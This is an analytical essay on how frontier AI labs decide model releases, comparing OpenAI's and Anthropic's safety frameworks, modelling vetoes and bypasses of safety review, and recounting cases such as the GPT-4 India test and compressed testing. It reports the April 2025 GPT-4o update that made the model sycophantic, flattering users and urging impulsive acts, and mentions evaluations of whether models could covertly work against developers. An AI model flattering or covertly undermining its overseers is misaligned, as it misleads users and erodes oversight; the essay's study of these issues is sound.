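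Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what kind of evidence the decision-makers now receive. Its first part makes an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The first of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Some claims are modest, such as the sixth, that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also has a section on review before internal deployment, a stage that a rule about public release would miss. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it.

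In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. Ambiguous test results constrain decision-makers less than clear ones, so the decision depends much more on who makes it and what they want.

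### The rules side by side

The two companies differ most in how many executives decide, and in whether the board acts before or after a decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, 15 April 2025; *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2, October 2024 to February 2026; version 3.0, 24 February 2026; version 3.3, 26 May 2026 |
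| Who gathers evidence | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Staff, in Capability Reports under version 2; the company, in Risk Reports under version 3 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Authors of the Capability Report, under version 2 |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together, under version 2 |
| The board's part | May reverse a decision | Must approve the Risk Report, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk, under version 3 |
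| What is on record | The group's advice and reasoning, internally; reasons for major deployments, publicly; no explicit duty to disclose an override | Reasons for continuing with development and deployment, in Risk Reports under version 3 |

Amazon's advisory review, described earlier, is closer to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's.

### Where product and engineering appear

Neither product nor engineering has a named role in OpenAI's release procedure. OpenAI calls the Safety Advisory Group "cross-functional", so people from both functions may sit on it, but the framework reserves no seats for them. The 2026 document lists who may propose changes to it, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and "executive leadership". The heads of product and engineering are not listed by title,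 but "executive leadership" could include them.

Product and engineering are understandably absent from a document about severe harm, since whether Heron is too expensive or likely to crash under load is a question for the company's ordinary management. They still have influence, because a launch needs a product team that wants it and engineers who can make it work. Each can probably hold up a release by not being ready. The safety function can't delay a finished model this way, so it depends much more on the written rules, which make its advice optional.

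OpenAI requires several people to agree in other parts of its work. Its 2025 framework calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the 2026 document lists approval by several parties among its controls on access to unreleased model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic described similar plans for its own weights. An engineer at OpenAI may therefore need a colleague's approval to access Heron's weights, while the chief executive can approve Heron's release alone. There are reasons for this difference, since access requests are frequent and a dishonest employee acting alone could steal the weights unnoticed, whereas releases are rare and public. Still, these controls show that OpenAI can require a second person's consent before work proceeds.

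### How a grading study scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, were grouped into four areas. One was governance, which covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The study gives each developer a score on each criterion, with quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

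Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance was slightly higher, at 20 per cent.

The study also calculated that a developer matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. The gap between the median score and this best-practice score was widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. One interpretation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but still have to develop some methods of analysing AI risk. A company could therefore adopt clearer decision rules without waiting for a scientific advance.

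The study found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final decision or a right of veto. This makes it hard to predict what a company would do if its safety team objected. OpenAI's rules, however, make clear that its safety group would not have the last word.

Few of the frameworks described a senior executive with dedicated responsibility for risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without giving details. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal audit. According to the study, such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

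These percentages measure how closely the documents match one ideal of risk management, taken from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Someone with a different ideal would weight the criteria differently. The study states that its scoring involves judgement and assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's 2026 document.

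### What the documents cannot show

A group's real authority can be greater or smaller than the formal authority that written rules give it. If OpenAI's chief executive has never rejected the advisory group's advice, the group might work almost like a veto holder, or it might have learned to recommend only what the chief executive would accept. In both cases, the records would show that leadership followed the group's recommendations. Telling the cases apart would require earlier drafts of the advice or honest accounts from people who took part in the discussions.

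In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had not fully met the requirements in several cases. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, so they could have underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The episode suggests that a company can break its own rules unintentionally, and it shows how much outsiders depend on what a company chooses to report. The lapses concerned testing, and nothing in the review indicates whether anyone had objected to a release.

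ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims. If the case proceeds, it could reveal internal records of what safety staff advised and how executives responded, which no framework provides.

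The same article describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will have access to internal material such as models, training data and monitoring systems, and to discussions with the researchers responsible. They will first examine the models and safeguards, including whether a model could covertly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. This could improve the evidence that reaches the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. ITPro's list of questions for the evaluators does not include whether the chief executive follows the group's advice.

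## Why authority moves to the chief executive

Suppose the company that built Heron goes further than OpenAI or Anthropic and gives its safety, product and engineering functions a binding veto each. The chief executive announces the rule, and for two years everyone follows it. But she granted the vetoes herself, so she can withdraw them or make an exception for one model without anyone's permission.

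### A veto granted by management is a promise

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that formal authority exists only at the top, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can still delegate informally by promising not to overturn certain decisions. No court will enforce that promise, so she keeps it only if breaking it would harm her more later than it benefits her now.

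In a simple version of the model, T is the one-time gain from an override, V is how much better off the company is in each period with a trusted veto than without one, and d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the chief executive gives the next period relative to this one. If she overrides safety, she gains T today, but nobody trusts the veto afterwards, so she loses V in every later period. Weighted by d, those losses add up to dV + d²V + d³V + ... = V × d/(1−d). The promise to respect the veto holds as long as T is no larger than this total.

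If V is 10 and d is 0.9, the limit is 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, so she resists any temptation worth up to nine years of a trusted veto. If d falls by a third, to 0.6, the limit falls by five-sixths, to 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15.

The value of d depends on both her patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which the veto matters. Suppose she weights next year at 0.9 but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that by then the company will have failed or fallen too far behind to catch up. Her d is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, although she is just as patient as before.

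V is also harder to see than T, which usually comes with a revenue forecast. V consists of things like safety staff working harder on tests because the results can change the outcome, or an engineer reporting a problem in March instead of June.

The calculation assumes that people notice an override. If staff would learn of it only half the time, the expected loss halves, and the limit falls from 90 to 45. Even a visible override may damage trust less than the calculation assumes. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. When the standard is a judgement, a chief executive who breaks her promise can call it an honest disagreement about evidence, sometimes correctly. A bypass is even harder to notice than an override, and the next section discusses sworn testimony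 about that problem with OpenAI's safety board.

Whether a promise holds depends on the largest temptation to break it. A promise that survives nine routine releases may fail on the tenth, so a clean record on small decisions is weak evidence about a large one. Expecting to give in also makes the promise harder to keep. If the chief executive thinks she has a one-in-ten chance each year of facing a temptation she will give in to, she has less future trust to protect. Her effective d falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the limit for ordinary releases falls from 90 to about 43.

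In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) start from a different premise, that a contract, a corporate charter or the law can give a subordinate a right that the boss cannot revoke. Both premises can be true of the same company. A veto has more force in a charter than in a company policy, where it is little more than a promise by management. Anthropic issued version 1.0 of its scaling policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Many of those revisions may have been improvements, but they show how easily a company can rewrite such a document. At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say over changes to the framework. Not For Private Gain describes agreements that require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions. This report later discusses that duty and other designs that make a veto harder to override.

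### What a race or a share listing does to the promise

A race raises T because the company that releases second loses revenue. Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a company holds a model back for four months, customers might therefore be able to get something similar for free. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

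A race can also lower d. If the chief executive believes, rightly or wrongly, that the next model will decide which companies survive, she has little reason to protect a reputation whose benefits are five years away.

A funding round or a public listing ties the temptation to release a model to a specific date and sum of money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and ultimately charged $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It issued about 956 million new shares, so each dollar of the share price raised nearly $1 billion. If a safety team had held back an important model in early November and the news had lowered the price by $5, the company would have raised almost $5 billion less. Nothing suggests that this choice arose, but a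 safety team considering a refusal in the weeks before a listing would know roughly how much money it might cost the company.

The pressure continues after the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders and other large holders up to a year. Employees with shares, including those who review models, therefore have a personal interest in the share price around the date they can sell. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

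Critics of the listing tend to make only this point. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites an email in which the Wharton professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. But money can also raise d. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and a company with that much is unlikely to fail because it held back one model for two months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

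This is the kind of promise that Baker and his co-authors describe. Making it in public probably raises V, because customers and staff can now hold him to it. It is less clear whether anyone could enforce it. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, a complaint made in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This protects the promise from impatient investors, who can't force the founders to release a model, but it also leaves investors unable to make the founders hold one back.

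The trust is the more likely enforcer, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also concluded that Anthropic does not intend to slow the pace of development on its own. Amodei's pledge to take as long as necessary is slightly at odds with that, though a company could refuse to release a particular model it thought unsafe without slowing development in general.

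### When safety has the veto and engineers have the information

Even if a chief executive keeps her promise, the safety team may not control releases. Aghion and Tirole explain why with a model in which a principal has formal authority and an agent proposes a project. Each may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

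In a three-way veto, the safety team resembles a principal and the engineering team its agent. Suppose the engineers always know what a model can do, while the safety team finds out for itself in 30 per cent of cases. The engineers then effectively decide the other 70 per cent. Suppose also that the engineers' preferred plan gives the safety team, on average, 80 per cent of the benefit it would get from its own preferred plan. Across all cases, the safety team then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86 per cent of that benefit. It could be fairly content and not notice that it controls less than a third of the decisions.

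The dependence often starts with small practical matters. To test Heron properly, the safety team needs a version without its safeguards, time on the company's machines and someone to explain the logs. It also needs to know that the version it tested is the one engineers plan to ship. Engineers control all of these and have their own deadline, so they can delay the tests just by putting launch work first, even if they have no wish to hide a danger.

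Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. Full test transcripts are fairly hard information, while an engineer's message that the refusal rate "looks fine" is soft. A safety team that receives only such messages has little to base a veto on.

Giving safety a veto can make this problem worse. In the model, an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's may tell her less when she has formal authority, because he fears what she will do once she is well informed. If their aims are close, her authority may encourage him to tell her more. An engineer who thinks safety blocks models for trivial reasons will volunteer less about Heron than one who thinks safety usually has good reasons. The agent also has less reason to investigate, because his findings can determine the outcome only when the principal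 is uninformed. That is 70 per cent of the time if she is informed 30 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent if she is informed 90 per cent of the time.

Lack of time has the same effect as lack of information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Their example is the external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A safety reviewer who first sees Heron in June is in much the same position. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" because its models now contribute to its own research. If that happened, even a safety team with a perfect formal veto would be approving models it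 had not had time to understand.

But a safety team that lacks information can also refuse. Aghion and Tirole's model makes refusal unattractive by assuming that the agent's proposal is, on average, better than doing nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a new factory but less so for an AI model that could be dangerous. Suppose one AI model in ten is unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one does more than nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The safety team should then refuse any AI model it has not been able to examine. Counting missing test results as a refusal would also give engineers a reason to supply them.

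A safety team informed only 30 per cent of the time would refuse at least 70 per cent of models, and each refusal would give the chief executive another opportunity to gain T by overriding it. The team's lack of information therefore makes the promise harder to keep.

Boards face the same problem. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but it learns about a model later than he does and mostly from his staff. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) profiles Zico Kolter, the academic in charge of the board's safety committee. However able he is, he depends on employees for what he knows about a new model. Directors must also agree among themselves before they can act, and Aghion and Tirole point out that requiring several superiors to agree makes intervention harder.

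OpenAI's chief executive already had authority over releases under the company's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, so this arrangement did not result from the slow weakening of a veto. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group existed to help leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. The chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore said Sam Altman and his leadership team made the release decision, which the board could reverse.

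### How deadlocks send decisions upward

A company that starts with three real vetoes needs some way to deal with disagreement. Safety refuses to approve Heron, product insists on releasing it in June, and engineering sides with product. After two weeks someone suggests asking the chief executive. This seems sensible, and everyone agrees to accept her answer.

The same thing then happens with the next model. With the error rates used earlier, three independent reviewers disagree about 27 per cent of safe models and 48 per cent of unsafe ones. If one model in ten is unsafe, the chief executive has to decide on about 29 per cent of all models. The reviewers unanimously approve only 0.8 per cent of unsafe models, so she decides nearly every case in which an unsafe model might be released.

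If the chief executive judges each disputed model afresh, independently of the reviewers and as accurately as any one of them, the company releases 10.4% of unsafe models (0.008 + 0.48 × 0.2) and blocks 2.8% of safe ones (0.001 + 0.27 × 0.1). A majority vote among the three reviewers would give the same rates. Letting her settle disputes therefore removes all the extra protection that unanimity provided over a majority vote, though it also wrongly blocks fewer safe models than unanimity did.

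A chief executive under pressure to launch may do worse. If she approves half of the disputed unsafe models, the company releases 0.008 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 24.8 per cent of unsafe models, more than the 20 per cent that a single ordinary reviewer would release. The two rates are equal if she approves 40 per cent of the disputed unsafe models. She could also do better than these figures by asking why the safety reviewer objected and giving that objection more weight than the other two approvals.

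Appeals also change how teams behave before a dispute. If the product team expects the chief executive to favour a launch, it has little reason to compromise with the safety team, which in turn has reason to save its objections for disputes it thinks it can win. Managers soon start asking the chief executive what she thinks before they hold the first meeting. She then usually makes the decision, even though the written rules still include all three vetoes and nobody has formally overridden one.

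Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who deals with the same people repeatedly can restrain herself by building a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A chief executive could send most disputes back to the three functions for further discussion. But a disagreement about whether a model is dangerous is likely to count as important, so she would still decide the cases where an independent veto is most valuable.

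The chief executive may gain less control than the rules suggest. If she hears every dispute, she has less time for each, and an overloaded superior tends to approve what better-informed people propose. If engineering writes the briefing and product supplies the forecast, she could end up adopting their shared view. The two functions that wanted the launch would then hold much of the real authority, even though the formal authority is hers.

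### The case for one decider

Many people who have run a company would say that she should decide, and that the rules should admit it.

Speed is the most obvious reason. If researchers find a new way round Heron's safeguards on a Friday evening, a company that needs three approvals to ship the fix may leave the hole open all weekend.

A single decider is also clearly responsible for the release. If three people sign and the release goes wrong, each can point to the other two signatures. Someone who decides alone can't do this, so she has more reason to read the report. Aghion and Tirole's work supports this point. In their theory, spreading the gains from intervention among several superiors weakens each one's reason to intervene.

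The chief executive also answers for both kinds of mistake. A safety team that blocks a useful model is rarely held responsible for the lost revenue, and a product team that pushes out a dangerous one may have moved on by the time the harm appears. Somebody has to weigh lost revenue against possible harm, and the chief executive is responsible for the whole company. Finally, if Baker and his co-authors are right that a boss can always overturn the decision, calling the safety team's power a veto may mislead staff and the public about who is in charge, whereas an openly advisory review would at least be honest.

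I expect most of this to persuade anyone who has watched a committee miss a deadline, but it justifies a single decider much better for some decisions than for others. Speed matters most for a fix, a small update or a withdrawal, and a company can let one person order any of these without letting her release a new model alone. A second opinion is worth a few weeks' delay when the company is about to publish Heron's weights, because it can never recall them.

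The company can also make the chief executive accountable for a release without giving them sole power over it. It can still require the safety team's consent, much as Anthropic's earlier policy had its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. On the earlier figures, even if the two relied on the same report half the time, they would wrongly release 12 per cent of unsafe models, compared with 20 per cent if the chief executive decided alone.

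The chief executive does not answer equally for late launches and unsafe releases. A late launch reduces the next quarter's revenue, while an unsafe release that causes no harm has no consequences for her. Much of the harm from a bad release would also fall on people outside the company. Holding her responsible afterwards requires someone with the power to do it, and it is doubtful that anyone has that power where founders control most of the votes.

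One person also tends to repeat her errors. If the chief executive underestimates biological risks for Heron, she will probably underestimate them for its successor, and no colleague will have the power to stop her. She usually also negotiates with investors and promises them a launch date, so the person whose judgement the company would rely on is the one most tempted to override a veto.

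## How a release can avoid review without an open override

A chief executive who overrides the safety team in front of her colleagues will find that some of them trust her promises less afterwards. She can avoid most of this loss of trust while leaving the written veto unchanged. The model may never reach the safety team, or may reach it a few days before a launch that nobody is willing to move. The team may also review the model properly and object, but then someone presents user numbers that make the objection seem fussy.

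Skipping the review does the most damage. With the error rates used earlier, three independent reviewers who must all approve a release let through 0.8 per cent of unsafe models. If one unsafe model in twenty skips review, the share released rises to 5.8 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008). Better reviewers would barely help, because even with perfect ones 5 per cent would still be released.

### The GPT-4 test in India

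OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance or the users' knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports this, citing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

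Well before that, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described the test to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft first denied that its tests in India had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the joint board's prior approval. That confirmation makes this account better supported than most accounts of a bypass.

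Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. If so, people at OpenAI knew about it in time to object, but their advice was not binding, and the board whose clearance Microsoft needed did not get to decide. This could happen without anyone planning to evade a rule, because a trial among some users of one search engine in one country feels like a test rather than a release, even though the users are members of the public.

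OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance. Keach Hagey, in the Wall Street Journal's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), reports that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Windows Central reports that Altman attended the meeting without sharing the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

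In another episode Hagey describes, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for documentation and found that the joint board had approved only one. A director who trusted Altman's statement would have wrongly believed that the other two had also been reviewed.

### Murati's testimony about a legal exemption

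In May 2026 a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Sam Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission. Jurors watched a video deposition in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

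Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

By her account, the review took place only because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and went to the lawyer herself. Someone more junior might have passed the message on without checking. Technical teams find a supposed legal exemption hard to question because they don't feel qualified to argue with lawyers and can't examine an unwritten opinion.

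Murati's position made her check more important. She managed OpenAI's engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. All the functions in a three-way veto therefore came under one person, who worked for Altman. If she had accepted the exemption and told her teams about it, they would all have heard the same thing from her, and three vetoes would have offered little more protection than one.

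Murati's testimony is limited because Peters gives Kwon's side only through her and includes no answer from Altman to the specific claim about the legal department. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him in 2023, he said it would be "a better question for them". OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Neither of these arguments about Musk's motives addresses Murati's account.

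Murati has interests too, since she now runs a rival company. But she described her complaints as purely about management, and Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'* reports that she had supported Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023, which would be unlikely if she had wanted him gone at any price. Her account is also compatible with an honest misunderstanding, in which Altman could have taken a lawyer's loose remark as an exemption.

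Several other accounts that seem to corroborate hers may largely repeat it. Hagey had told a very similar story a year earlier, naming the model as GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) relies on The Verge for the exemption claim. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, but he says in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he got screenshots for it from Murati and relied on second-hand knowledge.

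The trial did not settle whether Altman misdescribed a legal opinion. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) found that the exhibits mostly confused Murati's story of those events. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe, and its reporter had seen no decisive document in two weeks. The jury then rejected Musk's suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but that verdict concerned OpenAI's move away from its original structure.

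OpenAI has since changed its rules. It published its first framework in December 2023 (Tong, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*) and added a board committee in May 2024. OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025) describes the committee as overseeing "major model releases", so someone still has to decide which releases are major.

The 2025 framework deals with that problem more directly by having the Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases. Under that rule, Murati could have taken the question to the group, and neither the chief executive nor the general counsel would have decided it. But the group can rule only on cases that somebody brings to it, and the India test shows how a release can go ahead without anyone doing so.

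### Testing after the launch date is fixed

A reviewer can also receive the model with too little time to examine it. Testing is usually the last large task before a launch, so delays in earlier work shorten the testing period. Suppose a company plans four weeks of tests for its model Heron before a fixed launch date. If training overruns by three weeks, the safety team has one week left, even though nobody decided that one week was enough.

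Testing could take months when OpenAI was in less of a hurry. OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to probe GPT-4 for six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

The process was much faster for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers completed them in a single week.

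OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team said top executives had fully supported the team. He said he had warned them in April that time would be tight, and they had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests revealed anything alarming.

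The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, and it weakens the case that the result was decided in advance. An objection would have meant somewhat lower quality but no delay to OpenAI's launch, so testers had less reason to keep quiet. But the plan did little for the Safety Advisory Group. The team had warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, so it had to advise on the release under the same deadline as everyone else.

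The Wall Street Journal's Deepa Seetharaman gave a somewhat different account in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). She reported that staff had nine days for the tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. According to her sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. OpenAI's safety report, published in August 2024, rated persuasion as borderline "medium", and the framework then in force allowed the release of models rated medium. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the underlying results. But OpenAI published its findings three months after launch, too late to affect the decision.

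A company spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testing time had instead shrunk. Citing eight people familiar with the process, she wrote that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for some evaluations. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. METR, one of the outside evaluators, publicly made a milder complaint, writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

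OpenAI told Criddle that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reply is reasonable for questions that testers already know to ask, because a script can run in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

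A rough calculation shows how much automation would have to speed up testing to make up for a shorter review. Suppose testers find half of a model's dangerous capabilities within eight weeks, half of the remainder in the next eight, and so on. In 26 weeks they would find 1 − 0.5^(26/8), or about 89 per cent. In one week they would find 8 per cent. If automation made each week as productive as four, they would still find only 29 per cent in one week. Real testers do better on a new model because they already know where to look, but they could also miss whatever is new about it.

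Criddle also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical". That may be true, but a reviewer can't confirm it without testing the final version, and the schedule leaves no time for that.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous people who were unhappy enough to talk to reporters, so they may make the process sound worse than it was. Sherwood News interviewed OpenAI's outside testers after the company released another model, o1, in September 2024. Most of them thought OpenAI was taking safety seriously and found the process robust and well thought out. But a careful process can still be too short, and outside testers usually don't see how much time the advisory group has to read their findings.

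### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had access to an update to GPT-4o before its release, and some felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI released it anyway because its test results were good. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

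OpenAI explained the decision on 2 May in a post-mortem called *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. The company had made several training changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

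The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, though its researchers were working on related problems.

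The company therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and the unease of some experienced people. It chose the measurements and later called this the wrong decision. In its post-mortem, it wrote only that "we" decided, so readers cannot tell who weighed the two kinds of evidence or whether any of the testers could have held the update.

According to OpenAI, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave a stronger account to Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B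 test had been more likely to come back to the new version each day. If these employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI described in its post-mortem, and the user data that outweighed it was also commercially attractive.

The user data was also poor evidence against sycophancy. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and experts feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If they report unease, the chance that the update is seriously sycophantic is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or about 36 per cent. If users like 80 per cent of sycophantic updates and only 60 per cent of sound ones, a positive A/B test raises that chance to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.054), or about 43 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the chance rises with any numbers that reflect people's liking for flattery. OpenAI treated the good result as a reason to discount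 the experts, when it should probably have made their concern more credible.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat issues such as hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models earlier.

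This changed what counts as evidence, since a tester no longer needs a number to have a legitimate objection. But the post-mortem does not name anyone who can insist on blocking a launch, so the commitment still depends on testers persuading whoever makes the decision. A veto would have let a tester hold the April update without persuading anyone.

OpenAI's framework for severe risks would not have filled the gap. A new version, published nine days before the rollout began, no longer tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrading of deception a mistake, according to Fortune (2025). A safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. In any case, flattery would probably fall below the framework's threshold for severe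 harm.

### Previews and minor versions

OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small. Companies still have practical reasons to treat some updates as small, since engineers change popular models often and a month-long review of a trivial fix would be excessive. But if small updates get a lighter review, the product team has an incentive to call its update small.

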